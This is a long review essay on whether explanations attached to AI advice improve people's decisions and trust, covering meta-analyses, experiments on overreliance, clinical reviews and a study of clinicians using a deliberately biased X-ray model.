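The top row is relevant to a hospital considering buying its first alert, with explanations included, and the bottom row to one deciding whether to add explanations to an alert it already has. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 patients without help, 79 with an alert, and 80 with an alert that gives reasons. The alert with reasons adds ten correct diagnoses compared with no help, but the alert without reasons would have added nine.

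A difference of 0.52 means that the average person with explained advice did better than about 70% of the people working alone. A difference of 0.09 means that the same person did better than about 54% of the people who had advice without explanations, where 50% would mean no benefit from the explanations. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, which helps explain why most experiments find no effect.

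The small benefit may be smaller still. Haag rated the risk of bias as low in 17 studies, high in four, and gave the other 12 an intermediate rating of "some concerns". The most common worry was that researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups or checked that the groups were similar. For explained advice against advice alone, the estimates rose with the risk of bias:

| Risk of bias | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
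|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Neither the low-risk result nor the estimate without the high-risk studies is statistically significant. Haag calls the middle result significant (p = 0.02), which is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero. The risk rating was slightly lenient, because a study could count as low risk without an analysis plan published in advance. Still, the low-risk interval reaches 0.14, so a small benefit remains possible. The larger gain over no help doesn't show this pattern. It was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns.

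No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. Compared with advice alone, feature attributions raised accuracy by 0.11 and examples raised it by 0.07, while counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the type of explanation. A counterfactual might help someone explore how to qualify for a loan but only slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly.

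The inclusion rules limit what these averages cover. Haag kept only tasks with a right and a wrong answer, which excludes estimates such as a house price. Participants had to see the explanation while deciding, so the analysis can't show whether people learn from explanations and do better later. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations, such as the egg-cooking study by Chakraborty and colleagues. Most of the included experiments tested post-hoc explanations, so Haag could not compare these with interpretable models.

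*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles and reached much the same result earlier, with less data. Decisions made with explained advice were better than unaided decisions by 0.59 standard deviations (0.39 to 0.79), and better than decisions made with advice alone by 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30). Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations had no additional effect, but the second interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit or a harmful effect, and Haag's estimate lies well inside it. They also calculated that the true effect of adding explanations in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so a hospital that added them could find its doctors' decisions clearly better, clearly worse or anything in between.

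The two analyses share some articles, so they are not independent. They also define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted showing the AI's confidence ("87% sure") as an explanation, while Haag counted it as part of ordinary advice. This difference can matter a great deal, because a confidence score may be all that people need.

### Accepting wrong advice along with right

An average close to zero could mean that people ignore explanations. It could also mean that explanations make people follow both correct and incorrect advice more often, and that the two effects cancel out, as with explanation A in the earlier loan example.

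Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reported a similar result from a large experiment. They noted that in almost all the earlier experiments where explanations had seemed to help, the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's advice and explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded participants to follow the AI would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood it, and they would have done best by copying every answer.

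Bansal and colleagues chose cases that people and the AI judged about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as a short argument written by a person or highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. Workers earned a bonus for each correct answer and, on the reviews, another for clearly beating the AI's score.

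On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. With the highlighting added, the figure was 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person, which should have been better than any the software could generate, did not significantly improve overall accuracy either.

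The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy there by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. People working alone got most of those cases right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some obvious errors and became more careful. This is a guess made after seeing the data, but it fits the idea that an explanation helps only people who can already recognise a bad answer.

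The researchers also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers whenever it was unsure. As intended, people agreed with the AI less in those cases, but overall accuracy did not improve; people who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs meant to make people think harder, for example by having them wait for the AI's advice or decide before seeing it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that these designs reduced overreliance, but that people also rejected correct advice more often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a team that picked the design users said they trusted most would have picked the wrong one.

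### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance, or accepting wrong advice from an AI, is partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the chance of catching a mistake. An explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch. Explanations in many earlier experiments did not do this. For instance, participants who had to answer questions about a passage found reading the AI's reasons about as much work as reading the passage.

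A simplified version of the argument shows what it predicts. Suppose a correct answer is worth B, the AI is right with probability p, and checking always reveals the right answer but costs effort worth c. Accepting the advice brings p × B on average, and checking brings B − c. So checking is worthwhile only if

c < (1 − p) × B

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer pays 50 cents, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a correct answer pays one cent, almost no effort is worthwhile. The same formula suggests that people will check a more accurate AI less. At 98% accuracy and 50 cents, the limit falls to one cent, so a sensible person would let the rare mistakes through.

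Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea by asking 731 people to pick the true exit from four options in a set of mazes. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time gave them advice. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit the AI chose, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Following a coloured line to look for a wall is much faster than solving a maze that size. When the researchers wrote the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people overrelied about as much as with no explanation. They overrelied less when each correct answer paid 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small extra test, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants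 accepted a wrong answer.

These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the maze is an unusually favourable case because a path proves that an exit is correct and anyone can check the path. A SHAP chart of a patient's sepsis risk does not prove the diagnosis, so making the chart easier to read would not make the diagnosis easier to check. The closest medical equivalent to the highlighted path might be a link to the one test result that contradicts the alert.

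People may not read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which online participants predicted whether university students would drop out. To check attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those tested missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. Participants' accuracy still rose from 65.5% before they saw the advice to 72.3% afterwards, close to the AI's 73%.

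The hidden test somewhat overstates the problem because it appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read further. Across the experiment, people spent about 46% less time on the advice when it agreed with them. This is efficient, but it makes an explanation least likely to correct a mistake that the person and the AI share.

### Counterfactuals with ranges

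A more recent experiment tested whether a different form of explanation would work better. An ordinary counterfactual gives exact changes, such as "with 20 square metres less living space, the model would have valued this house at €50,000 less". An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as 18 to 26 square metres less. In theory, the range gives people a better idea of how the model behaves.

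In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 online workers estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Each participant saw either no explanation, SHAP scores, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. People who saw interval counterfactuals made significantly better estimates than those who saw no explanation. They also chose the AI significantly more often when they could later either make an estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect.

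Röber and colleagues call this clear evidence that intervals are superior, but also report no significant differences between the types of explanation. Ordinary counterfactuals narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), so they may work almost as well.

It is also unclear whether the intervals helped people understand the model. Participants who had seen them were no better at predicting the model's estimate for a new house. Since people tended to make larger errors on their own than the AI did, they could have improved their estimates simply by staying closer to its figure. The advantage in choosing the AI also disappeared when the researchers hid some facts about the house. Röber and colleagues used only one model and did not vary its accuracy, so they could not test whether the extra reliance was warranted. People might have relied just as much on a bad model with the same explanations.

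### Explanations from language models

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons are arguments that the answer is correct, and they may not describe how the model reached it. Readers can compare an argument with the facts, so in principle these reasons could be more useful than a SHAP chart for checking an answer. But language models write fluently even when they are wrong.

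In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, and half of those answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with links to real and mostly accurate sources, and some with both.

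The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI and how accurate this made them. The last column is a calculation of how accurate they would have been if 90% of the AI's answers had been right and they had behaved the same way.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy with a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
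| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers (11 points against 4.6), so accuracy rose slightly overall. Sources were the only addition that clearly helped people tell the two apart, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.)

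The best design depends on how accurate the model is. When the AI was right half the time, people did best with sources alone. If it were right 90% of the time, they would probably do better with both sources and an explanation, because they would gain more from accepting right answers than they would lose on the few wrong ones. Even then, they would be less accurate than someone who copied the AI every time. People might treat a more accurate model differently, so the last column is only a rough guide. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models available at the time were much more accurate than 50%.

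Explanations sometimes revealed that an answer was wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so simple arithmetic would have refuted the answer. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often, which would make its wrong answers harder to catch.

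Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. Those who did were more accurate, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Explanations also made participants more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. The share who wanted to ask one fell from 71.4% to 28.2% when the answer was right, and almost as much, from 65.3% to 27.6%, when it was wrong.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reported a similar result from an experiment in which people judged whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately. The AI's written explanations made people more willing to accept its correct suggestions but less willing to reject its wrong ones. In most versions of the task, people with the AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time.

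Explanations might be most valuable when the person knows something that the AI does not. For example, a doctor may see that a patient looks much better than the test results suggest, and the AI's explanation could remind her that it has not taken the patient's appearance into account. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested such a case in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, in which 752 online participants decided which job applicants to hire. For the first 20 applicants, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for how well the applicant's personality suited the job, the most important of the three. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

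Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also watched a short or long version of its reasoning appear on the screen. The reasoning persuaded participants even after they had the extra rating, the most important fact, which they knew the AI lacked. At that point, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw the short version, and 81.7% if they saw the long version.

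Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to make less use of what they knew. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2% among people who saw no reasoning, but only by 15.0% among those who saw the long version. Part of this gap may be due to a difference in initial accuracy. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 decisions, when following the AI was sensible, so they had less room to improve. The smaller improvement doesn't prove that their final decisions were worse. Their higher agreement with the AI is stronger evidence of overreliance. The participants were not recruiters, who might have been more confident in their own judgement.

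Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that written reasoning is so persuasive because phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look as if it thinks, and therefore as if it could take over a person's judgement. They suggest that AI's reputation for exceptional intelligence then makes people willing to let it do so. They describe the evidence that people defer in this way as anecdotal, and they ran no experiment.

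The hiring experiment supports them only in part. Participants who saw no reasoning still saw the words "AI is thinking", so the suggestion of thought alone can't explain the difference between the groups. Seeing the reasoning made people agree more, but they may have found the argument convincing without believing the AI had a mind.

Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This would prevent some overreliance, but people would probably also reject more right answers, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment when the model gave only an answer. If the model is very accurate, discouraging such questions could cause more mistakes than it prevents. Designers could instead put links to sources above the explanation and highlight any contradictions in it, as Kim and colleagues suggest. Both changes would make a wrong answer easier to check,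 though Kim and colleagues advise testing them on users first.

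## What reviews of medicine and other high-stakes fields find

Many of the experiments on decisions tested members of the public who had little at stake. Clinicians know more about the task, answer for their mistakes and often have an opinion before they see the AI's advice, so explanations might affect them differently. Three clinical reviews counted how many studies found that explanations increased trust, and the shares ranged from 40% to 73%. The reviews probably differ more because of which studies they included and what they counted as an increase than because clinicians' attitudes changed.

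### Ten studies, two totals

Rosenbacke and colleagues searched two databases in March 2023 for studies that recorded some form of trust among practising clinicians who used or assessed a machine-learning system with explanations. They screened 778 articles and kept ten. Explanations increased trust in five of these studies and could raise or lower it in two, depending on the explanation. The review's abstract reports no effect in the other three, but its full text reports no effect in only two and describes the third, which had two physicians as participants, as inconclusive.

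In the preprint's abstract, Rosenbacke and colleagues write that explanations increased trust in 70% of the same ten studies, counting the five that found an increase and the two with mixed results. The published abstract reports the two groups separately, so its figure is 50%. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but 70% is misleading because the two mixed studies could equally support a claim that explanations lowered trust in 20%.

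The five studies that reported increased trust are also weaker evidence than they seem. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI's results explainable were more inclined to trust it, but this is only a correlation between two opinions. In an online study of pathologists by Evans and colleagues (2022), 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but people are not always good judges of what changed their minds. A study of antibiotic resistance did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how the researchers measured trust.

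Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians AI advice on X-rays, with or without marks on the image as an explanation. The marks had no meaningful effect on physicians' confidence in their diagnoses. But emergency and internal medicine physicians made more accurate diagnoses with the marks (p = 0.042), while radiologists showed no clear benefit (p = 0.12). In a count of effects on trust, this result is a failure, even though the explanation may have helped the doctors who had the most to gain.

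The two mixed studies, both by Naiseh and colleagues, help explain why results vary. In the first, physicians and pharmacists thought aloud while making decisions about cancer drugs. Some skipped the explanations because they were slow, complicated or redundant. Others misunderstood them or looked at them only to confirm what they already believed. In the second, with 41 practitioners, explanations made people more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones.

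Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies. None tried to establish how much trust was warranted.

### Why the imaging review is more positive

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found an increase, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease. Of the 34 that measured diagnostic performance or decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no change and one found a decline.

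Most of these studies are too recent for Rosenbacke and colleagues to have included them. Ud Din and colleagues searched until November 2025, and 23 of their 51 studies came out that year. They also accepted a wider range of evidence of trust, including questionnaires about accepting technology and ratings of how plausible an explanation looked. Twenty of the studies had no comparison group or condition, so the researchers could report that clinicians rated an explained system highly, but not that the explanation caused the high ratings.

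The count for diagnostic performance has a similar problem, because it can include comparisons with clinicians who had no AI. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans on their own, then with the AI's prediction, then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. Ud Din and colleagues cite the overall rise of six points as an example of a positive effect. But the prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of the six points, and the further gain with the heat map was not statistically significant. They acknowledge this later in the review, where they also mention that 31% of the changes of mind prompted by explanations were wrong.

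About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians. Small studies often miss real effects, so a success rate of about 70% is suspiciously high. The missing comparisons may account for some of the successes, and researchers may also have been less likely to publish disappointing results. Ten radiologists who each read hundreds of images can still provide useful evidence about diagnosis, but little about how radiologists in general feel about explanations.

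Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and eight at low risk. These add up to 52, so there is a mistake somewhere. The diagnostic results they describe from the eight low-risk studies are discouraging. The heat maps had no clear benefit for the neurosurgeons. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate and had no effect on trust. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw an accurate model's predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses.

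Only six of the 51 studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Explanations helped in two, did harm in two, made no difference in one and had mixed effects in one. In one of the studies where they did harm, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time on cases chosen because the AI had misclassified them. The two studies where explanations helped both used designs meant to make clinicians think twice. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases.

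Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples, and explanations based on medical concepts such as anatomical landmarks, are more promising than heat maps. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. The strongest study they cite compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heat map and had 118 participants, whom they describe as non-experts even though their review required health professionals. The closest comparison among specialists comes from two separate studies of prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar explanations poorly. In the other, seven different radiologists responded well to interactive explanations based on medical concepts.

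### Larger studies and less favourable results

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 health professionals. This rule excluded 222 papers at the last stage and left 45, of which 19 tested explanations. Its results are much less favourable than those of the imaging review.

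| Review | Participants per study | Effect on trust | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 2 to 295 | 5 up, 2 both ways, 2 no effect, 1 no conclusion | Not counted |
| Ud Din and colleagues | 1 to 118, about two thirds with ten or fewer | 24 up, 7 mixed, 1 no effect, 1 down | 23 better, 6 mixed, 4 no effect, 1 worse |
| Jackson and colleagues | 30 or more | 4 up, 3 no effect, 3 down | 5 better, 6 no effect, 2 worse |

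The share of studies that found increased trust falls from 73% in the imaging review to 40% in the review by Jackson and colleagues, and the share that found better performance falls from 68% to 38%. Differences other than size may contribute, since Jackson and colleagues also covered written cases and electrocardiograms, and their trust column includes related attitudes. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because the 40% and 38% are based on only ten and 13 studies. But the pattern fits the suspicion that small studies without proper comparisons make explanations look better than they are.

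The review's abstract states that explainable AI "increased clinicians' trust", but trust increased in only four of the ten studies. In two of the three studies where trust fell, the AI had been explaining wrong advice, so the clinicians were right to trust it less. In two other studies, explanations made clinicians accept more of the AI's correct advice, and their performance improved. Advocates of appropriate reliance would hope for the results of these four studies. In three studies, however, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

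Jackson and colleagues conclude that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made wrong advice more persuasive. There are too few studies of either effect to say yet which is more common. The effect probably depends on whether the explanation contains a mistake that a clinician can recognise.

### What clinicians say they want

Some reviewers looked at trust in the whole system instead of the effect of adding an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. In 28 of the 57 (49%), clinicians reported more trust, more confidence or more willingness to use the system. The studies tested many kinds of AI tool, and the increase could have come from good performance, training or an easier workflow, so the 49% is not a success rate for explanations.

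The same review includes ten studies in which clinicians trusted the AI too much or too little, and some in which their trust collapsed after they saw it make an error. Strong and colleagues classify 11 studies as showing trust that matched the AI's competence, although only six of the 57 studies used a measure designed to check this. Most relied on clinicians' self-reports.

Interviews are better suited to finding out what trust depends on. Of the 27 studies of health workers that Tun and colleagues reviewed, 16 were purely qualitative. Clinicians wanted transparent systems, but also training, reliable performance and control over the final decision. In one of the studies, clinicians who treat depression cared whether colleagues used the system and whether researchers had validated it in randomised trials. Clinicians who used the TREWS sepsis system expressed similar views.

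*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, reviewed 22 studies, 17 of them qualitative. It found that clinicians mostly asked for explanations of individual cases, such as which features mattered for a particular patient. They often mentioned heat maps as a reason to trust a system, but heat maps have done little for diagnosis in the better imaging studies, so clinicians may be asking for something that reassures them without helping them.

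Some of the obstacles had nothing to do with explaining the AI's reasoning. Doctors in rural Chinese clinics told researchers that they saw too many patients to use an AI adviser properly, and that it recommended tests and medicines their clinics did not have.

Clinicians' opinions can also look better in a summary than in the original studies. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) classified clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. One of the neutral entries is an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues (2024), in which finding the AI more explainable was associated with worse performance in neurology decisions. Another is a study of heart patients in which explanations made clinicians more confident but did not change their decisions.

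Gambetti and colleagues describe one experiment that compares different ways of explaining the same prediction. Hur and colleagues (2025) showed 63 clinicians predictions of how much blood a patient would need in chest surgery, either alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and a clinical explanation. The version with the clinical explanation produced the most trust, satisfaction and acceptance. This may be a reason for developers to translate SHAP charts into medical language, but higher acceptance alone doesn't rule out that a fluent clinical explanation could also make a bad prediction more acceptable.

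### A test with a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients. The causes of this condition are hard to tell apart. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

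According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, the experiment worked like this:

1. Every clinician diagnosed two patients without AI. Average accuracy was 73%.
2. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.
3. Each clinician diagnosed six more patients with the AI's help. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.
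4. In a ninth case, the clinician got advice from an imaginary colleague instead.

The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted low bone density, a sign of age rather than pneumonia. The researchers deliberately made this fault easy to see. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team expected clinicians to notice it and ignore the predictions.

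| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were less accurate with the biased models mainly because they diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to prevent this. According to the University of Michigan, Jabbour attributes this to the fact that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A hospital doctor may see a red patch over a bone without concluding that the model has confused age with illness.

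These figures also show how an AI system can help on average and still harm a particular group. If a share q of the predictions were biased and clinicians always reacted as they did here, the gains and losses with explanations would cancel out when

4.4 × (1 − q) = 9.1 × q

This gives q ≈ 0.33, so the AI would raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of its predictions were biased. Without explanations, the limit would be about a fifth. At a hospital where only one patient in ten was over 80, the AI would improve diagnoses overall but make them worse for those oldest patients.

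The experiment has limits. It was an online survey, the participants were younger than average, and each of them saw only six cases with AI, so they had little chance to learn how the model behaved. Radiologists might have understood the heat maps better. The experiment also tested only one kind of explanation, and a sentence such as "this prediction is based mainly on the patient's age" might have worked where the heat map failed. It is still much stronger evidence than a survey of ten enthusiasts. Although it tested heat maps on X-rays, it cannot be in Ud Din and colleagues' review, because the largest study there had 118 participants and this one had more. Jackson and colleagues included it among the six studies in which explanations had no effect on performance.

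Jabbour suggests that researchers should carefully validate models to find such biases before hospitals use them. Ghassemi and colleagues take a similar position.

### Evidence from real care

Experiments with written cases can't show what happens on a ward, where a wrong diagnosis has consequences and clinicians aren't paid to look at the screen. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Ud Din and colleagues list four out of 51 that involved real or nearly real patient encounters.

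The results of those four differ. The emergency physicians who saw heat maps did not change their diagnoses. A study in three centres reported a significant improvement in diagnosis, but Ud Din and colleagues do not say how much of it came from the explanations and how much from the AI's predictions. In a study of pregnancy ultrasound, 46 clinicians in six hospitals rated one kind of explanation useful in 72.4% of cases, but this rating does not measure outcomes.

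Other trials have followed patients, but they tested AI systems as a whole. Strong and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an asthma management system, which recorded patients' attacks, and an evaluation of a sepsis alert, which tracked deaths and how often staff acted on the alert. Such trials can show whether a system helps patients, but not whether its explanations contribute anything. Ud Din and colleagues found no imaging study that measured how explanations affected patients' health, and none that followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the AI or stopped reading the explanations.

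AI advice may also influence clinicians less in real care than experiments suggest. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies of systems in use, one a randomised trial on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children and the other on emergency triage. Clinicians tended to reject the AI's advice when it contradicted their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. The purpose of an explanation in such cases is to persuade a doctor who is wrong to reconsider, but it might also persuade one who is right to follow bad advice.

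### Expertise, first judgements and time pressure

Expertise was the most studied factor in the research that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. AI advice helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two. Experts usually trusted the AI less. In two studies they were also less likely to follow wrong advice.

This caution can be sensible because the same explanation may help some users and harm others. Suppose an AI is right for 80% of patients, a trainee for 60% and a specialist for 90%. Always following the AI would raise the trainee's accuracy by 20 percentage points and lower the specialist's by 10. An explanation that made both follow the AI more often would therefore tend to help the trainee and harm the specialist, unless it also helped the specialist see which advice was right. A trial that averaged their results might find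 no effect.

Experts may be better than non-experts at using an explanation when the AI is unsure. In one study, explanations of low-certainty advice helped only the experts. This fits the idea that people need to know a subject to judge the reasons an AI gives. However, in the neurology experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, the experts who found the AI most explainable did worse. Subject knowledge makes it possible to catch a bad explanation, but experts can still miss one.

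Clinicians' first judgement also affects how they respond to the AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn in their preprint that explanations that match a clinician's own view can lead to overreliance, while those that contradict it can erode trust. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and sees a heat map over the lungs may stop looking for heart failure. In two studies, clinicians who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's.

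It is unclear whether clinicians should form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. Strong and colleagues recommend this to keep clinicians thinking for themselves, but in one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians performed better when the advice came first. They could both be right, because seeing the advice first makes it easier to follow, which helps if the AI is usually better than the clinician but hurts otherwise.

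Time pressure makes it more tempting to rely on the AI and harder to check it. In one experiment, a time limit made clinicians' unaided diagnoses worse, but those who had AI advice relied on it and did as well as clinicians with no limit. That reliance may be reasonable if the AI is accurate, but Strong and colleagues also found studies in which time pressure contributed to overreliance. The clinicians in Naiseh and colleagues' interviews skipped explanations that delayed their decisions, so a long explanation may not help a doctor treating sepsis at night.

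### Lending, courts and driving

In *Trust in Human–AI Collaboration in Finance*, Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral found 114 publications from 2018 to 2025. These cover lending, but also chatbots, automated investment advice and the use of blockchain to trace food through supply chains, so the total overstates how much researchers know about loans. Mirabile and colleagues closely read the five most central publications in each of six groups. They report that surveys dominate the field, while experiments and long-term studies are scarce. They also found that researchers defined trust in several incompatible ways, from an emotion to a property of the infrastructure.

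Surveys can't show whether an explanation helps a loan officer override a bad refusal. The experiments on loan decisions described earlier come closer to testing this, but they don't amount to a body of evidence on professional lenders.

The evidence on courts and driving in the reviews described so far is even more fragmentary. Rudin discusses whether explanations of COMPAS are accurate, but does not test how judges respond to them. Scharowski and colleagues showed people videos of self-driving cars to test a questionnaire, not an explanation. Specialist reviews of law or transport may contain more evidence.

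Medical results apply to these fields only where the task is similar. A loan officer is in some ways like a doctor with a sepsis alert, since both get a score for one person, have other information about that person and can override the advice. But most clinical experiments use images, and the heat maps used to explain images have no close equivalent in a loan application. Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar, in *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data*, note that researchers have paid less attention to explaining predictions from records and measurements, the medical data most like a credit file. They also warn that a plausible explanation of such data can hide a false pattern, and there is no reason to think this risk is lower with a bank's data.

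Clinical findings about trust apply less well to courts. A doctor often learns whether a diagnosis was right, but a judge who keeps a defendant in prison never learns whether that person would have committed another crime. A judge also has to give reasons that a defendant can challenge. A program's explanation might be useful in an appeal even if it did not change how much the judge trusted the program, and clinical studies of trust were not designed to detect that benefit.

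Driving is the poorest match of the three. A doctor under time pressure usually has at least a few minutes, while a driver may have two seconds to decide whether to take the wheel, which is too short to read a chart of feature contributions. An explanation would have to be a very short warning, or come before or after the journey, when it could affect whether people use the system again but not what they do in the emergency.
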